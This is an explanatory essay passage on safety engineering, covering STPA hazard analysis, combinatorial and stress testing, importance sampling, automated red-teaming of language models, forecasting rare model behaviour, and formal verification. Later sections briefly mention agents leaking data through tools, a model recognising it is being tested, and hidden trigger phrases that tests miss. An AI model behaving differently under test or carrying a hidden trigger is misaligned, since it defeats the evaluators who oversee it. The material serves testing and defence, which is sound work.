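The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, and none that names a cause. "The mobile network fails" would be a poor choice because it draws attention away from other reasons a car might stop. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "Stationary cars must not block a road that emergency vehicles need".

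In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. For the fleet, a simple version has three levels:

| Controller | What it controls | Main actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations managers | The fleet and its staff | Suspend the service, recall cars, call in more staff | Number of cars in service, staff reports, calls from the city |
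| Remote assistants | Any car that asks for help | Confirm that it is safe to go | The car's request and camera pictures |
| Driving software in each car | Brakes, steering and motor | Go, stop, pull over | Sensor readings and the assistant's answer |

Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which STPA calls a process model. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island, for instance, thought the reactor had plenty of water. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast scans, lists missing, delayed and unclear feedback among the usual reasons human operators act unsafely.

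### Unsafe actions and their causes

The third step is to take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the action is missing, someone or something gives it when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. A confirmation has no duration, so the last row of this table uses the car's own action of stopping:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
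|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody answers a car that is waiting in a traffic lane | Obstruction |
| Wrongly given | The assistant confirms while a pedestrian is crossing | Collision |
| Mistimed | The answer comes ten minutes late | Obstruction |
| Wrong duration | The car stays stopped long after the way is clear | Obstruction |

In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action identified in the third. An answer might come late because an assistant is not paying attention, the camera picture is unclear or the mobile network is slow. It might also come late because hundreds of cars have asked at once and every assistant is busy.

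Whether the analysts think of the surge depends heavily on their diagram. A drawing of one car and one assistant would give them no reason to consider a queue, but they could hardly miss the question of numbers if they drew the whole fleet sharing one group of assistants. A 2014 blog post about Leveson's work, *System safety engineering*, had already observed that a road full of autonomous vehicles is itself a system, and asked how the cars would respond to something unusual, such as a truck blocking every lane.

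Engineers can then turn the surge into a requirement they can check. The number of assistants needed is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each answer takes. If 800 cars each reach a dark junction every five minutes and request help every time, they send 160 requests a minute. At half a minute per answer, that would keep 80 assistants busy. The company must either have that many available or let the cars manage without an answer. Testers can also recreate the scenario by switching off every traffic light in a simulated city.

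The managers' actions should be analyzed in the same way. They could suspend the service too late, for example because they don't know how long the queue of requests has become. The alert that Waymo added after the power cut provides this missing feedback.

This example benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows about the power cut will draw the diagram with a shared group of assistants and think of the surge at the fourth step. A team working a year earlier might have listed only the inattentive assistant and the slow network. The Waymo cars that ran out of power in heavy traffic on 4 July 2026 are a fairer test of the method. The hazard of obstruction covers them, but the analysis of confirmations does not lead to an empty battery. To find that scenario, the team would have had to examine a different action, such as recalling cars to charge.

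### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found and many more, took much less time and cost much less. Some of the evidence supports this claim. Kim, in a slide presentation on STPA, describes its use on a US missile defence system that had already been through the standard analyses. Two people found so many flaws in three months that the government delayed deployment by six months to correct them. Kim also describes a trial by Japan's space agency, in which STPA found everything in an existing fault tree analysis of an unmanned spacecraft, as well as design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions that the fault tree did not include.

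Independent comparisons are less one-sided. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not react. One researcher found 22 hazards using STPA, and another, who had not seen those results, found 21 using FMEA. Of the 30 different hazards they found between them, eight came only from FMEA. The paper's summary gives 13 hazards found by both methods and nine found only by STPA, but its item-by-item list gives 11 of each, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two from FMEA.

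By either count, STPA missed hazards that the older method found. Most of the eight involved component failures or software. Only the older method missed hazards from interactions between components, as STPA's supporters would expect, but it missed just two. STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages. A different person applied each method, so some of the differences may come from the analysts.

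Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a larger comparison with 21 students in three groups. Each group used all three methods, one each on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students had to write safety requirements for the software and had up to two hours for each task.

| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
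|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100 per cent because each figure is one method's share of the total requirements from all three. It therefore compares the methods, but does not show how many of the requirements for a safe system the students found. STPA took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim, but it still produced slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students were beginners, so experienced analysts might work at a different pace.

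Other researchers have reached favourable or mixed conclusions. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* judges STPA better than functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do. In *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, Sun, Li and Zio (2022) examined the four methods on an automatic braking system and discussed combining them. Combining methods seems sensible, since either method in Sulaman and colleagues' study would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards if used alone.

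These studies mostly count hazards or requirements, but a longer list is not always better, because analysts can divide one hazard into three, and a list of 30 may still leave out the one that matters. A better test is whether analysts who do not know about a real accident can use a method to find its cause. Leveson and Thomas say that only STPA succeeded in some such tests, but they give no details in the handbook's introduction, and they are the method's main advocates.

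### Use on AI systems

Analysts can apply STPA to a neural network without being able to interpret its weights, because the first three steps concern what a controller does, not how it decides. If a perception network misses a pedestrian, it gives the braking software wrong information, and the analyst can record that hazard without knowing why the network made the mistake. The fourth step, identifying causes, is harder because there may be no further explanation than that the training data did not include the case.

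Self-driving cars were an early use of STPA. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), Graubohm, Loba and colleagues report that the method is suggested by ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when a vehicle has no fault. They apply STPA to automated driving, criticise parts of its theory and propose additions. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveys the method's use on systems with learned components and proposes an extension called DeepSTPA. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method into a guideline for AI developers. It works through three real cases, concludes that the steps apply readily, and revises the guideline after a trial with graduate students.

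More recent work applies STPA to advanced general-purpose models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and that the leading AI companies did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) studies how people might lose control of such models and identifies eight system-level hazards.

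*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes turning the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce. An AI agent may combine its tools in ways nobody intended and, for example, leak sensitive data. If an agent can read customers' records and send email, STPA would identify emailing a customer's record to an outsider as an unsafe action. Developers could then block any flow of data from the records to an outside address. This rule does not depend on the model behaving well, but it protects only against the flows that the developers identified.

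### What the analysts may miss

STPA is manageable because it does not examine every combination. For a system with 100 control actions, the table at the third step has 400 entries, four for each action, whereas 100 parts can form about 10³⁰ different groups. But the table treats one action at a time, so if an accident requires two unusual events together, the analysts have to think of that combination themselves at the fourth step.

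The analysts' imagination therefore limits the result. A reviewer can check that the table has an entry for every action in the diagram, but has no similar way to check that the diagram includes every connection or that the scenarios include every cause. As Kroll and colleagues point out, the behaviours that designers assume are possible may be only some of those the real system can produce.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which about 60 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried STPA. They found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But they also noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' skill, and that the agency had no specific criteria for judging that skill or the results. This would matter most if a company applied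 for a licence mainly on the grounds that STPA had found all the significant hazards.

Better procedures and larger teams can help. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduces a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help newcomers, who get stuck at this step, and partly to make gaps easier to find. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat and Salmon) found that individual analysts performed poorly with a related method, but that their results improved significantly when pooled. Experts also thought that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. Pooling helps less when analysts all overlook the same things.

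Analysing a large system also takes a lot of work. If each of the 400 entries had five possible causes and each cause took 15 minutes to examine, the analysis would take 500 hours, and the team would have to revise it whenever the design changed. Language models can do some of this work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested them on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that the models completed STPA tasks with a high degree of accuracy. But a model that helps with a safety analysis can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds, among other problems, that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system.

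For some systems, no one can draw the whole diagram. The handbook recommends placing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can control, which leaves out a rival trader's program or another country's weapons. Analysts can assume that these will behave in the worst possible way but cannot constrain them.

### The lifeboat argument

Some protections, like the containment building at Three Mile Island, work whatever the cause of the accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that it is usually impossible to predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accidents or reduce the harm. They point out that ships carry lifeboats even though nobody has predicted everything that could sink a ship.

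The robotaxi fleet could have a rule that any car stopped in a traffic lane must pull over after one minute, with or without an answer. This would help during a surge of requests, a network failure or some other problem nobody had thought of. The analysts would need to identify only the obstruction, which is far easier to foresee than its causes.

The rule would still fail in some cases. A car with an empty battery cannot pull over, and on a jammed street it may have nowhere to go. Lifeboats are similarly useless if the ship sinks before the crew can launch them. A tightly coupled system may leave very little time between the hazard and the loss.

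A protective device can also fail for the same reason as the thing it protects, or cause an accident itself. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the water from the emergency feedwater pumps. Dulac and colleagues describe an accident that a safety feature caused at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Each protective device therefore needs its own hazard analysis, which should check whether the event that makes the device necessary could also disable it.

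## Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

A hazard analysis can suggest far more situations than engineers have time to test, but they can still learn a good deal from a few well-chosen tests. One method picks tests that together cover every small combination of settings, and another uses an algorithm to steer a simulation towards failure. AI developers also have other models write test prompts, and use statistics to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a small sample.

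### Covering every small combination

Most recorded software failures have depended on only one or two conditions, and combinatorial testing relies on this pattern. For *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. The three researchers compared their results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions.

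In one NASA system, a single condition triggered 67 per cent of the failures, and three or fewer conditions triggered 98 per cent, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010). If no failure needs more than three conditions, testers do not have to try every combination of all the settings. They only need a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of any three settings appears at least once.

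Testers can build a small array by hand. Suppose they want to cover every pair of five on/off switches, A to E. Any two switches have four joint settings: both off, both on, only the first on, and only the second on. In test 1, every switch is off. Each switch is then on in exactly three of the next five tests, with a different three for each switch.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
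| 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | off | off |
| 5 | off | on | on | on | off |
| 6 | off | off | on | on | on |

Six tests are enough to cover all four settings of every pair among ten switches, which have 1,024 combinations in all. Every switch is off in test 1, which covers "both off" for every pair. Each switch is on in three of the other five tests, and no two switches have the same three. Any two groups of three tests chosen from five share at least one test, so every pair is on together somewhere. Because the groups differ, each also contains a test that the other lacks, which covers the two settings where one switch is on and the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each of the ten switches can have its own group.

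This array does not cover every triple. A, C and E are never all on together, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) gives 13 tests that cover every triple of ten switches. For a device with 34 switches, which has about 17 billion combinations, 33 tests cover every triple and 85 cover every group of four. So few are enough because each test sets all 34 switches and therefore tries one combination of settings for each of the 5,984 triples.

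Adding more settings requires few extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. NIST has produced test sets that cover more than 2,000 settings. The number of tests grows much faster with the number of values per setting. A device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, would need roughly 20,000 tests to cover every combination of values for any four inputs. Testers usually have to divide a continuous quantity such as speed into a few ranges and assume the software treats all values within a range alike.

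NIST checked the method against 36,626 tests that covered every combination of chosen values for a standard used by web browsers. An array of 1,818 tests that covered every four-way combination of those values reproduced all 72 failures from the full set, but an array that covered only three-way combinations reproduced only 27. In another trial that Kuhn and colleagues describe, students at the University of Texas at Dallas tested four software packages from a subway control system. They found 22 bugs with 296 tests. The company's own 438 tests found seven, one of which the students missed.

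The advantage of combinatorial testing over random testing can be small. On a network simulator, 752 combinatorial tests found 14 configurations in which the network could lock up, while the same number of random tests found between 10 and 13 on average. A large set of random tests covers many combinations of a few parameter values by chance.

The six-condition limit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the records include only failures that happened and that someone could explain. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 had enough information for researchers to count the conditions. A failure that needs ten conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to appear in the data. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that testers can never know in advance how many conditions they need to cover, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and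 Assurance* says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

They also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. Researchers have since developed arrays that cover order as well. Six events can happen in 720 orders, but ten tests are enough to cover every possible order of any three. The collision between AWS's Enactors depended on four steps: the slow Enactor's check and write, and the fast Enactor's update and clean-up. Each Enactor performs its two steps in a fixed order, so only six sequences are possible, and testers could have run them all. But they would first have had to think of the slow Enactor's check and write as separate events, with time for something to happen in between.

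A covering array combines only the settings that someone has listed. An array for Waymo's cars would have combined a dark traffic light with overloaded remote assistants if both had been listed. If the assistants had been left out, covering larger groups of settings would not have helped.

### Steering a simulation towards failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search a simulation for failures, favouring the most likely ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. An industry standards body accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to the existing system, TCAS.

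Random simulation of aircraft encounters uses most of its running time on uneventful flights. In a set of almost six million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700. A near collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The search begins with two aircraft on courses that might bring them close together. The algorithm controls the random choices in the simulator, which determine how the pilots fly when they have no instruction from ACAS X. After each run, it receives a large reward if there was a near collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the aircraft at their closest, so runs that came nearer to failure score higher. It then explores variations on the higher-scoring runs more often, while still trying some others. The algorithm does not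 need access to the inner workings of ACAS X.

The score also includes the logarithm of the probability of each step. Without this term, the search could produce many useless collisions in which a pilot flies absurdly. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how likely the whole sequence is. Three manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in ten, add up to −6.9, but a single manoeuvre with a probability of one in 100,000 scores −11.5. If both lead to a near collision, the three ordinary manoeuvres get the higher score.

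Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters and found near collisions in 18. They chose aircraft that were likely to come close and then searched for failures, so this result does not estimate the risk. In one encounter, ACAS X issued an instruction, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then started to climb. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the reversal came too late because of the pilot's delay in responding. Neither the software nor the pilot had malfunctioned, so testing the two separately would miss this kind of interaction. Other discoveries were less useful, such as an encounter that combined a very fast turn with a very fast descent, which the researchers considered extremely rare in practice.

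They also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Engineers can use the same technique after a software update to look for failures that the previous version did not have. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied stress testing to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The technique found more failures than the methods they compared it with, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

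When a search finds no failure, the testers don't know whether none exists or the algorithm missed one. The simulator also limits what the search can find. In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the algorithm could not have found a near collision that began with a wrong altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

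### Measuring how often a rare failure happens

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failures but does not measure how often they would happen. To measure that, testers can use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous events more common in the simulation and then give each resulting crash a smaller weight to correct for this.

Suppose a self-driving car crashes only if another driver cuts in front of it and then brakes hard. On real roads, a cut-in happens on one trip in 1,000, and hard braking follows one cut-in in 1,000, so the car crashes on one trip in a million. Testers raise both probabilities to one in ten.

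| | Ordinary simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of hard braking after a cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Crashes expected in 10,000 trips | 0.01 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Estimated crash rate | Almost always zero | About 1 in a million |

The weight is the real probability of the events divided by their probability in the simulation. Here each event is 100 times as common in the simulation as in reality, so the weight is 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. A hundred crashes with this weight count as 0.01 of a crash, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives a crash rate of one in a million trips. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce 100 crashes.

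Real traffic has far too many possible events for testers to set such probabilities by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a neural network trained to set them. The network controls the cars around the one being tested. These cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability the network has learned. Most driving contains no danger and the network learns nothing from it, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data, which in one training task meant discarding 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

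On a simulated two-lane highway, the method raised the crash rate from one in 6.3 million tests to one in about 310. To estimate the true rate to within 30 per cent, ordinary simulation needed 190 million tests and the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold rise in the crash rate because the new method's crashes had unequal weights, so it needed about 290 of them to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in ordinary simulation. The reduction at a simulated roundabout was similar. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

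They also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This tests the car's real hardware, which a pure simulation may represent badly, without risking a real crash with another vehicle.

In principle, the weights remove the bias from making danger more common, but the estimate can still be badly wrong if the testers increase only some of the dangers. In the example above, suppose pedestrians also cause two crashes per million trips, and the testers leave pedestrian behaviour unchanged. A simulation of 10,000 trips has a 98 per cent chance of including no pedestrian crash. If it includes none, the estimate would be about one crash per million trips when the true rate is three, and the 100 recorded crashes would make that estimate look precise. Running the simulation for longer cannot correct the estimate if the simulator has no pedestrians.

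### Using AI models to write tests

Training a search algorithm takes many simulated runs and a carefully designed score. Language models may take less work because they already have some general knowledge of what makes a situation difficult. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses two small language models on a laptop to test a simulated robot. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order, without hitting obstacles.

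The first model reads a description of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, then proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles. The second model criticises each layout, and the first revises it. The robot then attempts each revised layout 50 times in simulation. If the robot fails often enough, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it tries something different. The researchers used separate models because a single model approved its own work too readily.

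They generated 512 layouts this way and compared them with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the AI-generated layouts. The models also produced a written description of each layout, which helped show that several of the worst results came from dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. The robot could not detect when it was boxed in, so it kept trying until time ran out or it pushed an obstacle aside.

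Part of the advantage may come from crowding. The AI-generated layouts usually had the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random ones varied. A comparison with equally crowded random layouts would show more clearly how much the models' knowledge contributed. The models also covered less of the room because they tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. They sometimes broke the limit on the number of obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using their method alongside random generation. They tested it only with stationary obstacles and acknowledge that it has no absolute measure of coverage.

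Zheng and colleagues also see language models as useful for generating test scenarios, but only if something independent checks the output. Such a check can reject a layout that breaks the rules, but checking for situations the model never proposed is much harder.

Developers use a similar loop to audit language models, a practice often called automated red-teaming. One model writes prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, the model under test replies, and another program or model judges the replies. This can produce far more prompts than people could write. If the loop also uses the results to improve the next prompts, it can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss.

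Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe two ways in which this kind of search can mislead. It may find a prompt so strange that no user would write it, or it may miss a common problem because it varies the wrong thing. For example, an auditor that only rewords questions will not discover that a model misbehaves when a tool returns an error. An auditing model may also share weaknesses with the model it audits, especially if the same company trained both. The model under test may also recognise that it is being tested.

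### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Even if the test prompts are typical, the worst prompt among billions will probably be much worse than the worst in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast how much worse it will be.

They first estimate the chance that the model's reply to each test prompt will show the behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. A single trial would probably record a refusal, but many repeated trials would show that the chance of compliance is about one in 1,000.

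They then look at the prompts with the highest chances. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests, and their data roughly confirm, that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that the testers estimate from the ten highest chances in the sample. According to this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the testers have 1,000 prompts:

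| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *Q* | Chance for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | About 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | About 1 in 49 | Forecast |

The second column shrinks by a quarter at each step. A behaviour that looked negligible in the test would therefore appear in about one in 49 replies to the worst prompt out of 100,000.

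To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and withheld most of them from the forecast. Forecasts of the risk for 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the worst prompt were that accurate 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

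The researchers also forecast what share of prompts would exceed a given level of risk when no prompt in the sample did. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of six or seven is still precise enough to distinguish a behaviour that will appear every day from one that will appear once in several years.

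The method can also help auditors decide how to spend a fixed budget, such as whether to generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with a better model that costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 54 per cent from always picking the option that was more often better. When one option was more than 100 times as effective as the other, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

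Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. But a model could give real users the same information in many different words, and measuring the chance of that requires repeated sampling, which takes much more computation. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to measure such small chances. Its method searches through the model's internal activity, because text cannot change by tiny amounts and is therefore difficult to search gradually. The resulting estimates could be used in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues.

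In the experiments, the forecasts extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and it would be hard to check whether the formula still holds at that scale.

Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will be the same kind as those in the sample, although attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Better extrapolation cannot correct for an unrealistic test environment, which was the main problem with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. A hidden trigger would be even harder to forecast. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and no test prompt contains it, the ten highest probabilities in the sample provide no information about the phrase's effect.

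## What proof can and cannot establish

To show that a system has no failures, engineers need a proof that covers every case, because a search can run for years and still miss one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) defines formal verification as the use of mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system is correct with respect to a formal specification. Engineers write a precise model of how the system can behave and state the property they want in mathematical terms. They then prove that the property holds in every case the model allows.

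### Two traffic lights

Suppose two roads cross, and the lights for roads A and B must never both be green. The model has four rules:

- Both lights start red.
- A red light may turn green only if the other light is red.
- A green light turns amber, and an amber light turns red.
- Only one light changes at a time.

Two lights with three colours have nine combinations. Starting from red and following the rules reaches only five of them:

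| Light A | Light B | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Either light turns green |
| Green | Red | A turns amber |
| Amber | Red | A turns red |
| Red | Green | B turns amber |
| Red | Amber | B turns red |

Every change leads to another row of the table, so the lights can never leave these five states. No row has two greens, so the property holds however long the lights run, which no number of tests could show. Checking every possible state this way is called model checking. Real systems have far too many states to list by hand, so software examines large groups of them at once. Alternatively, people write a proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

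The result applies to the real lights only if the model describes them accurately. In the model, a light checks the other light and turns green in a single step. If each light has its own controller, time can pass between the check and the change. Controller A checks that light B is red, controller B checks that light A is red, light A turns green, and then light B turns green, so both are green at once. A model checker would find these four steps and report them as a counterexample if the model treated the check and the change as separate steps.

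A model checker could have found the collision between AWS's Enactors in the same way, without anyone having to imagine the order of events that caused it.

### Verified software and its surroundings

Researchers have verified some substantial programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into machine code. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, that the components withstood sustained attack by test teams.

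Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers store copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even if messages arrive late. In more than eight months, the researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems are larger and do more, but such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

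The researchers did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A safety check tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success when the proof software had crashed |

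Most of these bugs came from a false assumption about something outside the proof. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a type of connection that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the assumptions about communication hold, but users get the guarantee only on a network that meets them.

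Another bug was in code generated from Verdi's verified program, whose proof did not cover memory use. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, the healthy server helping it could run out of memory and crash. The recovering server could then crash the others one by one.

Faults in IronFleet's tools also interacted. The installation package contained incompatible libraries, which crashed the proof software, and another program treated the crash as a success. As a result, the system could approve any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. Each fault was small and easy for the developers to fix once they knew about it.

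Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew that the specification did not cover this protection, and did not consider it part of the property they set out to prove. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) objects that the study found bugs in formal specifications and proofs, not in the original protocols. The study found no bugs in the protocols, but 11 of the 16 bugs it did find were not in the specifications or proofs either.

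A proof therefore rules out every harmful interaction among the parts it models, including those nobody thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. It does not cover interactions with things outside the model, such as the network, the disk and the machine's memory. The proof is still a great help to testers, who can use it to decide where to look. In these systems, the connecting code and other interfaces were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a set of tests that concentrated on them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

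### Proofs about neural networks

In 2016, UNIDIR wrote that formal proofs of the behaviour of machine-learning systems were not currently possible. A year later, Guy Katz and other researchers published proofs about the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. They could prove, for instance, that a network never gives a particular instruction when the other aircraft is within a stated range of positions and speeds. Each network had five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers set by training). Some proofs took days, and some attempts did not finish.

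A small example shows how such proofs work. Many networks use neurons that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise output the input unchanged. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One such neuron receives *x*, another receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. The aim is to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is zero or more, the neuron that receives −*x* outputs zero, so the total is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the other neuron outputs zero, and the total is again at most 1, so the two cases together prove the tighter bound for infinitely many inputs.

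With 300 neurons, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good bounds make most of the splits unnecessary. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually designed never to accept a false property, even if that means sometimes returning "unknown" for a true one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual competition with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in its main track. The time limit for each ACAS Xu problem was under two minutes. The best tool settled 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its score shows that it settled at least some problems in every group, including one on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The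 teams that build the tools proposed many of the problems, so the success rate is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on networks in general.

Most of the properties are narrow. A typical one is that no tiny change to the pixels of a given picture will alter the label the network gives it. Others are that a controller keeps a small simulated aircraft stable and that an estimate stays within a certain range. The competition also included vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, but their makers had shrunk them to fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible.

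The guarantees are incomplete even for small changes to a picture. One network in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. Another network, trained to withstand changes four times as large, labelled 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the label for 35 per cent.

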